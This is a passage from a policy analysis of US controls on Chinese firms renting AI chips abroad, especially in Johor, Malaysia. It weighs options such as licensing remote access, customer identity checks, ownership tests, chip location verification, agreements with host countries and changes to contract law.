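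### Did the rules cause the move?

American controls gave Chinese companies a reason to rent chips abroad. In April 2025 the United States restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China. According to ServerNews, people familiar with the industry told the Financial Times that Chinese companies steadily increased their overseas training after that. A Singapore data-centre operator said the choice was obvious, because the best models need the best chips and renting them was legal.

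The timing is consistent with trade moving to weaker oversight, but other things changed around the same time. The Trump administration shelved the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, a month after the H20 restriction, and demand for AI compute was growing almost everywhere. DeepSeek trained its models in China on chips it had stockpiled.

Chinese rules also affected where compute was located, in both directions. Limits on exporting personal data kept some work for Chinese customers in China, but TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026) reports that Beijing limited the use of H200s inside the country while allowing some imports.

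American rules explain much less about why so many companies chose Johor. Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent chips in Japan, Australia or Malaysia under the same American rules. Johor had land, power and a short connection to Singapore's undersea cables. Singapore paused approvals for new data centres in 2019 because they used so much electricity, and some of the demand moved across the strait to Johor. CNA's *Malaysia's curb on non-AI data centres seen as 'strategic throttle'* reports that Malaysia had about two dozen data-centre sites in 2020, two years before the first American chip controls on China.

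American companies also came to Malaysia, although they could use the same chips at home. The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* reports that Google, Amazon and Microsoft are among the main clients of Malaysia's listed data-centre builders. Malaysia has secured electricity for 12.3 gigawatts of planned projects, which is attractive to companies that struggle to build in the United States.

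Even without chip controls, Chinese companies would have rented some capacity in the region. ByteDance and Alibaba use data centres there to serve customers outside China, and Mint notes that Malaysia has friendly relations with Beijing and a large Chinese-speaking population.

Economists have studied a similar question about polluting factories. In 2004, Brian Copeland and Scott Taylor distinguished the claim that stricter rules push some production abroad from the stronger claim that weak rules decide where an industry settles. They found better evidence for the first. Evidence from Johor likewise suggests that American rules pushed Chinese AI training out of China, while power, land and nearby Singapore did much to determine where it went.

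The legal scholar Anu Bradford argues that the European Union can influence foreign companies partly because its consumers cannot easily move elsewhere. A company that rents compute can move, but it will need American-designed chips almost anywhere it goes. The United States can therefore extend its rules to the new location, as it did in November, even if the host country tries to attract such companies with lighter regulation.

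Researchers could estimate the effect of the chip controls by comparing the growth in AI capacity of Chinese and American tenants in Johor. Suppose Chinese tenants' capacity rose from 100 to 300 megawatts after April 2025, while American tenants' rose from 100 to 180. If both groups would otherwise have grown equally, the controls would explain 120 of the 200 megawatts that the Chinese tenants added. That assumption is doubtful, because American companies had their own reasons to expand abroad.

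A better comparison would be between one company's AI chips and its ordinary processors. ByteDance's in Johor depend on the same power and cables, but only the AI chips are subject to the remote access rule. If its AI capacity there falls sharply in 2027 while its ordinary processing capacity stays about the same, the rule is the most likely cause. Researchers would need operators to report the two separately, and would need to start counting well before 19 November because some companies reacted early.

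### What companies and governments did

Nvidia began limiting GPU rentals to Chinese customers before BIS announced the rule. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia asked overseas cloud partners to find at least 51 percent of their business outside China. The Vanguard USA reports that the quota applies only to new business. According to ChinaTalk, American officials also raised concerns about a deal in which Tencent would reportedly have rented 100,000 chips from Oracle for five years, and Oracle dropped it in early November.

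Developers and lenders reacted to the rule within days. The day after it took effect, the Malaysian arm of Damac, a Dubai developer that provides infrastructure for Alibaba, abandoned a $49 million land purchase and gave up its deposit. Banks began reassessing loans for chips that Aolani planned to use for ByteDance, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. DayOne and the Australian company Firmus postponed stock-market listings, and AirTrunk delayed a $1.5 billion fundraising in Singapore. A banker in Kuala Lumpur told Mustaffa that the industry might need three to six months to understand its position.

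These decisions show that investors were worried, but not how much compute Chinese companies have lost. A postponed listing may also reflect the scandal at Nvidia, which broke in the same month. A Shanghai-based source told Mustaffa that up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia might never appear, while a Johor state official did not expect widespread cancellations.

Some operators had prepared. Mint reports that contracts in the region sometimes let the provider cut off a Chinese customer if American export rules changed. Aolani signed an American AI company in September and wants American companies to make up at least 70 percent of its clients by mid-2027. People in the industry think operators may have to cut prices to attract new tenants. If so, the provider in the running example would have less to gain from losing its customer, because it could no longer count on renting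 the 300 chips to someone else at $5.86 an hour.

Chinese companies that rent compute overseas expected slower progress. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts the company would train its Hunyuan models more slowly and delay updates. A person familiar with Moonshot said that its major releases, now about six months apart, could be more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas compute. But a late model would not prove that the rule had worked, because delays could have other causes. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that American developers were also stopping Chinese companies from training on their models' answers. Moonshot had also already suspended new subscriptions in July because it was short of compute.

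The Malaysian government chose to cooperate with the American chip rules. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reports that the government planned to inform all 117 approved projects of the requirements once Washington had explained them. After the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, the trade ministry arranged for operators to be told not to host or serve them. It also plans to make data centres disclose how many chips subject to American controls they import. Operators with Chinese tenants may soon have little chance of escaping oversight in Malaysia.

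### Where demand could move next

Trade could even move to the United States itself, because the remote access rule does not reach American data centres. The customer in the running example could move its whole contract to Virginia. Hindustan Times reports that Chinese companies are exploring data centres in the United States and Europe through local companies without obvious ties to China. The operator of a data centre in Europe would still need to consider the rule if the compute was really for a restricted-country company.

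Moving to Virginia would reduce the licensing requirements but increase the American government's power over the customer. Prosecutors could get a warrant for the provider's records, and a court could order the provider to stop the service. China's limits on sending models abroad might also apply. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify how its rules apply to American data centres, so a three-year contract there would be risky.

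The US government might prefer that arrangement. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* considers a scenario in which the Trump administration lets Chinese companies rent compute through large American cloud providers. It estimates that the United States would have seven times as much installed compute as Chinese companies can use in 2027, but only three to five times as much by 2030. With strict enforcement against rentals and smuggling, and no more H200 licences for China, the ratio would be twelve in 2027.

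Guo Shan of Hutong Research thinks middlemen might lease compute in Japan or Kazakhstan. The 12 million TPP threshold would still apply to a data centre in either country, so leasing there would help Chinese companies only if the supplier got a licence, stayed below the threshold or went undetected.

Some demand may not move. ByteDance could keep renting chips in Johor for TikTok's recommendations if BIS accepted that the data centre used them for nothing else. How much demand this exempts will depend on how strictly BIS checks, since the same chips can switch from recommending videos to training a language model.

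Chinese companies can also bring more of their work home, using stockpiled Nvidia chips or Huawei's. Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the total computing power of Huawei's output that year at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Smuggling is another option. Industry officials told Mint that some small operators with only Chinese customers might find it more profitable to disappear and send their chips to China.

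Prices could give an early sign of which of these is happening. If rents fell in Johor and rose in Virginia, tenants would probably be moving to the United States. If more chips were reaching China illegally, black-market prices there might fall. The black-market price of a B300 rack had risen sharply to $2.8 million shortly before the rule, according to Downing.

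## Choosing tools to close the gaps

A government that wants to keep advanced chips from certain companies can control the sale of hardware, the rental of compute or the identity of the customer. No single control covers every way of getting access:

| Gap | Example | Tools that address it |
|---|---|---|
| Rental | A Chinese developer rents chips in Johor that it may not buy | Licensing of the service, customer identification |
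| Shell companies | A new Singapore company hides its Chinese owner | Ownership tests, customer identification, rewards for informants |
| Resale | An approved tenant sublets its chips | Customer identification at each step, licensing that covers indirect access |
| Diversion | Someone flies servers from Malaysia to Shenzhen | Location verification, licences by destination |
| Non-cooperating host states | The country with the data centre won't inspect it or prosecute anyone | Licences by destination, agreements between governments |

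Changes to contract law can support all of these tools, because a provider is more likely to refuse a prohibited customer if it won't owe damages for refusing. A regulator choosing among the tools needs to ask what each one covers, what evidence it requires, how it would burden lawful users, where trade would move in response, and whether the regulator has the authority to use it.

### Licensing the service

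The remote access rule controls the transfer of chips. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS license remote access itself, which would settle most of the doubt about BIS's authority.

The House passed an early version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler reintroduced the bill in April 2025, and the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a narrower version, S. 3519, the month before. The table compares the House text, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), with the Senate text in US Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025):

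| | House bill (H.R. 2683) | Senate bill (S. 3519) |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, including those companies' foreign subsidiaries |
| Items | Anything subject to US export jurisdiction | Only items on BIS's control list |
| Kind of access | Any network connection | Cloud infrastructure only |
| Risk the Commerce Secretary must find | The use "could pose" a serious risk | The use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
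| Expiry | None | Ten years after enactment |

Which users a bill covers matters for indirect rentals, such as a Korean software firm training a model in Johor for a carmaker in Shenzhen. The House bill could cover the firm because it is foreign, but the Senate bill might not, because the carmaker never logs in.

Both bills could cover American data centres, which the remote access rule does not cover. If the customer in the running example moved its 300 chips to Virginia and logged in from Singapore, BIS could require a licence under either bill. The Senate bill covers only access from outside the United States, so the customer might avoid its licence requirement by having staff log in from California.

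Representative Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, described the House bill as narrower than it was. He told the House that it covered "foreign persons of concern" from four countries. That is the Senate's definition, but the text before the House covered every foreign person.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, supports the legislation but argues in its paper *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate's definition of cloud services is too narrow. The definition covers only infrastructure as a service, in which a customer rents computers and runs its own software on them. A customer could instead use a managed platform, where it uploads its data and the provider's software trains the model. In the Johor case, the customer could stop renting particular chips, buy training runs on the same 364 B200s and get the same model. IAPS would therefore add platform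 services to the definition, including any service that lets a customer train, fine-tune or operate an AI model.

The House bill goes further and appears to cover finished software that customers use online. IAPS points out that this would give BIS clear authority over access to AI models, which it lacked when it issued its June 2026 order against Anthropic. IAPS thinks Congress could use the bill to limit that authority, but the House text sets very few limits. An administration could therefore use a law about chip rental to decide which foreigners may use a chatbot.

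Under either bill, BIS would still have to write rules and then prove who had access to how much compute. The burden on lawful users would depend on those rules. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) warns of significant disruption, because for nearly twenty years cloud companies have designed their compliance around the idea that computing power is not an export. Latham & Watkins advise cloud users to plan for losing access while a licence application is pending. If BIS required licences only for infrastructure, trade would probably move first to managed platforms.

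The bill has not become law, although the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged Senate leaders in February to prioritise it. By December, Congress was close to passing another bill with some of the same aims, the AI Overwatch Act. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House had added provisions on Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the only lawmaker who still had to approve adding the Act to the annual defence bill.

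Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill. Accounts of the Overwatch Act also differ. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them, while Eastland describes a ban on sales for at least 18 months. A provider signing a three-year contract in December therefore cannot yet know how much of the contract the new law would affect.

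### Checking who the customer is

In January 2024 BIS proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of all their foreign customers. The companies would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, identify who ultimately owned each account, and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

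The proposal relied on two executive orders. President Trump signed the first, on identity checks, in January 2021. President Biden signed the second, which covered reports on AI training, in October 2023, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. BIS does not appear to have finalised any of the proposal.

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argue for such checks in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They compare cloud companies to banks, which have to know whose money they handle. A cloud provider can limit how much compute a customer gets and suspend access at any time, whereas a seller cannot take back a chip after delivery. Egan and Heim would apply the checks only above a high threshold of compute, so they would not affect small customers such as a student renting one chip.

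The case for identity checks is strongest for training large models, because few providers can supply enough chips and each has few customers of that size. Identity checks do less to stop resale. A provider can confirm that its tenant is a real Indonesian games company and still not know that engineers in Shenzhen are using the tenant's logins. The provider would also need to compare the tenant's chip use with the tenant's business, and require the tenant to check its own customers.

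The 2024 proposal also covered only American cloud companies and their resellers. The provider in Johor owns its servers and resells nothing, so it would not have had to check its customers. Foreign customers could have avoided the checks by moving to similar providers. The remote access rule reduces this problem by making server manufacturers ask foreign data centres about their customer checks.

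BIS can also impose checks through licence conditions, which need no new law. In January 2026 it began considering licences to sell some older AI chips to China. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026) explains that the conditions on these licences restrict remote use by companies from eight places, including China, Russia and Venezuela, and by companies with an ultimate parent in one of them. The conditions do not apply to chips sold without a licence.

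Employees often know things that customer checks miss. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would reward people who report export violations to BIS. According to Mangalorean.com's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, an informant could receive 10 to 30 percent of the fines BIS collects. If BIS collected the maximum civil fine of $1,860,000 for the last 31 chips in Johor, the reward would be $186,000 to $558,000. But the provider has no American assets, so BIS might collect nothing, in which case the informant would get nothing. The reward would work better at a company that would pay its fines to keep its American suppliers.

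### Deciding who owns the customer

An identity check gives a company's name, and an ownership test determines whether the rules treat it as Chinese. In October 2023, BIS based its test on where a company's ultimate parent is headquartered, to stop companies from obtaining chips through foreign subsidiaries, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023).

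A headquarters test is fairly cheap to apply, but a company can move its headquarters. A Chinese start-up could move its head office to Singapore and leave most of its engineers in Shenzhen. A test based on shareholding would still cover it if its Chinese investors kept their shares, but the regulator would have to decide how to count them. Suppose a Chinese group owns 60 percent of a holding company, which owns 60 percent of a start-up:

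60% × 60% = 36%.

If the regulator multiplies the stakes, the group owns 36 percent of the start-up, which passes a 50 percent test. If the regulator instead checks who holds the majority at each step, the start-up fails, because the group controls the holding company and the holding company controls the start-up. The second method is better at finding shell companies because it traces who can give orders.

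A broader test would depend on who appoints the directors, can veto decisions or supplies most of the money. It would cover a company whose Chinese backer owns 20 percent of the shares but has lent it all the money it spends. It would also catch some ordinary start-ups with a Chinese investor, and their lawyers could not be sure in advance whether the test applied.

All of these tests require reliable records. Company registers usually name the legal shareholder, who may be holding the shares for someone else, so investigators also need loan agreements, bank records and messages. BIS already applies the headquarters test, and it could probably adopt a broader one without new legislation. Companies would respond by selling shares until their stakes fell just below the limit or by using nominees.

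### Splitting compute to stay below a threshold

Suppose a provider has 20 million TPP to rent to restricted-country companies, about 555 B200s, and needs a licence to supply more than 12 million. It can split the chips between two separate sites or between two unrelated customers, with 10 million TPP in each half. Whether it then needs a licence depends on what the rule adds together:

| Arrangement | No aggregation | Rule adds a customer's sites | Rule adds a site's customers |
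|---|---|---|---|
| One customer at one site | Licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| One customer at two sites | No licence | Licence needed | No licence |
| Two customers at one site | No licence | No licence | Licence needed |

The provider can avoid the licence by splitting the chips unless they are counted together. The remote access rule counts sites together only if they are linked, and it does not clearly settle whether to count customers together.

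Counting only linked sites makes sense if the aim is to slow the training of large models. If B200s ran at 40 percent of their peak speed with 8-bit numbers, 555 of them could do 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about 116 days. Splitting them between two sites without a fast connection would slow training considerably, because the two halves could not easily train one model together and one half alone would take 232 days. But the split would barely affect a customer that uses the chips to answer prompts, because each site can serve different users.

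A rule that added up a customer's TPP across all its sites would need more evidence. The provider in Johor cannot see that its customer also rents 10 million TPP from a competitor in Sydney. A regulator would have to rely on the customer's own declaration or keep a register of large rentals, which would also hold commercially sensitive information about lawful customers.

Adding together the compute used by all of a site's customers requires only the operator's own records, but it can penalise a small tenant for another company's contract. A reasonable compromise would combine customers' use only if they share an owner, a source of payment or a model. Determined customers could still avoid this by renting small amounts from many operators, though their training would be slower and they would need more contracts.

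### Licences by destination

A licence requirement based on destination needs the least evidence, because BIS doesn't have to prove who will use the chips. The AI Diffusion Rule was the most ambitious version. Besides its country limits, it would have let trusted American companies build data centres abroad without a licence for each one. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) notes that these companies would have had to keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and 18 allied countries and territories.

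The November 2026 requirement for Malaysia and four other countries is simpler, but its licensing policy could influence their governments. According to the National Law Review, BIS will consider how effective a country's export controls are and how well it coordinates with BIS, so Malaysia's data centres might get licences more easily if the country allowed inspections quickly and shared login records. BIS can also act against countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

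These licences affect many lawful users. A Singapore operator in Johor whose tenants are all Japanese might avoid them by building its next site in the Philippines, which is not among the five countries. A smuggler might move there too. BIS has fairly secure authority to require the licences because it has long controlled goods by destination, but it would have to keep adding countries as trade moved.

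### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act deals with diversion. As introduced in May 2025, it would have required location verification on advanced chips before export, starting within 180 days of enactment, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. A House committee approved the bill in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that it would also make chipmakers report credible information about diversion. The bill is now due to join the defence package with the AI Overwatch Act. Eastland describes the current version as requiring either location tracking or a way to monitor inventory.

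One popular method of verifying a chip's location measures network delay. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware, proving which chip replied, and sends it back. The server times the exchange. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration of this method on Nvidia's H100.

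The time gives a maximum distance because no signal can travel faster than light, and in optical fibre signals cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore receives the signed reply after 4 milliseconds. The signal had to travel both ways, so the server halves the time:

4 ÷ 2 × 200 = 400 km.

The chip is therefore at most 400 km from Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, and a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Johor to answer for the missing chip, but that computer would not have the chip's key. It would have to forward the number to Shenzhen and wait for the reply, and the delay would reveal the distance. The method fails if the smuggler can extract the key from the chip.

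A slow reply proves much less than a fast one. If a busy network stretched the exchange with a chip in Johor to 30 milliseconds, inspectors could conclude only that the chip was within 3,000 km of the server, a range that includes Shenzhen. The measured time also includes the time the chip takes to sign the number, and each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the range. Even a fast reply may not identify the country, because Johor, Singapore and Batam are all within 400 km of the server. Inspectors would need several servers and would have to treat a slow reply as a reason to check again.

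None of this shows who is using the chip. The 300 B200s in Johor would return the same signed replies whether the tenant was a Japanese bank or a Chinese developer. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that Nvidia's own monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, has the same limit, because a company can use chips abroad without importing any components.

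Nvidia began requiring that software from new cloud partners in Southeast Asia in early November, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). On 30 November it extended the requirement to all non-American "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, but that Nvidia has not explained how it will punish operators who refuse.

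Customers install Nvidia's monitoring software on their own servers, and Nvidia cannot use it to switch off a chip. Jacobs argued in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it was unlikely to stop smuggling while operators could decline it. Making it compulsory would help, because Nvidia would then have a reason to send an inspector when a chip stops reporting. But a smuggler who has already sold the chips in Shenzhen may be gone before the inspector arrives.

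An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia's decision to require its own software weakens that objection, though tracking cooperative customers is much easier than tracking smugglers. Lawful operators would face some burden, since Nvidia's software, Fleet Intelligence, also sends the company data about how they use their chips. BIS could probably require location checks as a licence condition today, but the Act would extend them to chips that need no licence. Smugglers would then look for older chips without the feature, while companies that rent chips would have no reason to move.

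### Agreements with host states and allies

An agreement with Malaysia could require it to make large unlicensed rentals an offence, have operators keep login records for a year, and allow joint inspections.

In the running example, the provider would then have a much stronger foreign-illegality defence under *Ralli Bros* for withholding the last 31 chips, as long as it had applied for a licence. The United States could also obtain evidence and extradition more easily, because the rental would be a crime in both countries. In China, the provider could argue that it was obeying Malaysian law rather than implementing an American measure, though a Chinese court might not accept this.

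In October 2025 the United States and Malaysia signed a trade agreement that included promises to cooperate on export controls. Malaysia would have to change its own law to make a compute rental illegal there, because a promise between governments does not do that by itself. It would also have to weigh the tenants it might lose against the chip licences it might gain.

Agreements among allies matter because some of the largest Chinese rentals used data centres in Japan and Australia. The existing forum, the Wassenaar Arrangement, coordinates export controls on military and dual-use goods among 42 states. It decides by consensus and Russia is a member, so it is unlikely to adopt a control on rentals to Russian and Chinese companies. Singapore and Malaysia are not members. A smaller group of countries with many advanced chips could agree on the same threshold and ownership test, so that a customer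 could not gain by moving its rentals from Johor to Sydney.

Washington could also back its negotiations with a threat. Eastland explains that the Match Act, a bill on chipmaking equipment in the same defence package, provides for a period of talks with allies, after which the administration would have to impose the controls extraterritorially. Such a deadline can produce an agreement quickly, but it can also make the ally's government appear to be taking orders, which makes the agreement harder to defend at home. Trade would then tend to move to countries that had not signed.

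### Changing contract law

Even a provider that wants to comply may hesitate if it could owe $656,270 for withholding 31 chips. A legislature could remove this risk by making a contract void to the extent that it requires an unlicensed supply. The rest of the contract should stand. If the whole Johor contract became void because 31 of its 364 chips needed a licence, the provider could profit from causing the breach by renting out the other 333 at a higher price. If it regretted the contract, it might take on a second Chinese-owned tenant to cross the threshold and escape.

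A legislature could instead leave the contract valid and bar claims for damages. The EU's ban on Russian claims also blocks refunds. A fairer rule for compute would bar claims for the extra cost of replacement chips but let the customer recover its advance payment. If the customer is under sanctions, the provider could pay the refund into a frozen account.

Some providers will suspend service because they have misread the rules. British law already protects people from civil claims over acts they reasonably believed sanctions required, and the American emergency-powers statute similarly protects good-faith compliance. Suppose the provider cuts off 40 chips because it thinks BIS adds tenants together, and BIS later says it does not. A statute could protect the provider for 60 days if it promptly sought BIS's advice, suspended no more chips than necessary and stopped charging for them. Without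 such conditions, customers would bear the losses from careless or self-serving suspensions.

These protections depend on where the parties bring their dispute. Congress can tell American courts to reject a claim, but it cannot make arbitrators in Singapore treat an English-law contract as void. Parties could avoid the rule by choosing a law and a tribunal that do not apply it, and a Chinese court could disregard it.

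A treaty could solve part of this problem. Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement sets a precedent by requiring member states to treat certain "exchange contracts" as unenforceable if they break another member's currency controls. A compute treaty could similarly bar courts in every member state from enforcing rentals that break an agreed licensing rule. It would need careful drafting, because courts may read its terms narrowly. English courts have done so with "exchange contracts", and apply Article VIII mainly to exchanges of one currency for another.

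### Objections and replies

Critics object that these tools give American officials too much power over ordinary business abroad. The House version of the Remote Access Security Act could in principle cover a Brazilian accountant using American software. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that the bill might not affect every online service, because the Commerce Secretary would first have to find a serious risk. This safeguard is weak because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most BIS decisions from the usual requirements for public consultation and judicial review. Limiting the law to listed items and named countries, as the Senate bill does, would protect the accountant more reliably.

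American companies could also lose sales. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* argues that controls on remote access would probably limit innovation in the United States as well as in rival countries. Supporters of tighter controls reply that American customers are already waiting for chips, so other buyers will take any that China cannot use. That reply works for Nvidia while demand exceeds supply, but less well for a data centre operator in Johor that has borrowed money to serve Chinese tenants and cannot easily relocate.

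The most serious long-term objection is that controls will help Chinese chipmakers. Mondaq's *"America First" For AI Chips* reports that opponents of an earlier chip bill argued strict controls could alienate partners and drive them to Chinese suppliers. For now, Huawei makes too few chips to replace much of what Nvidia sells. But Chinese developers that lose access to Nvidia chips will buy more from Huawei, giving it money and experience to improve.

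The United States has tried to limit this substitution too. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS guidance from 2025 presumes that dealings in certain Chinese AI chips violate American export controls. A Johor operator that replaced its B200s with those chips could therefore still face American penalties, which strengthens the complaint about overreach. BIS could give foreign operators less reason to switch by quickly licensing chips for their other tenants. Congress raised BIS's budget by 23 percent for 2026, with some of the money reserved for semiconductor enforcement, but faster licensing would also need more staff.
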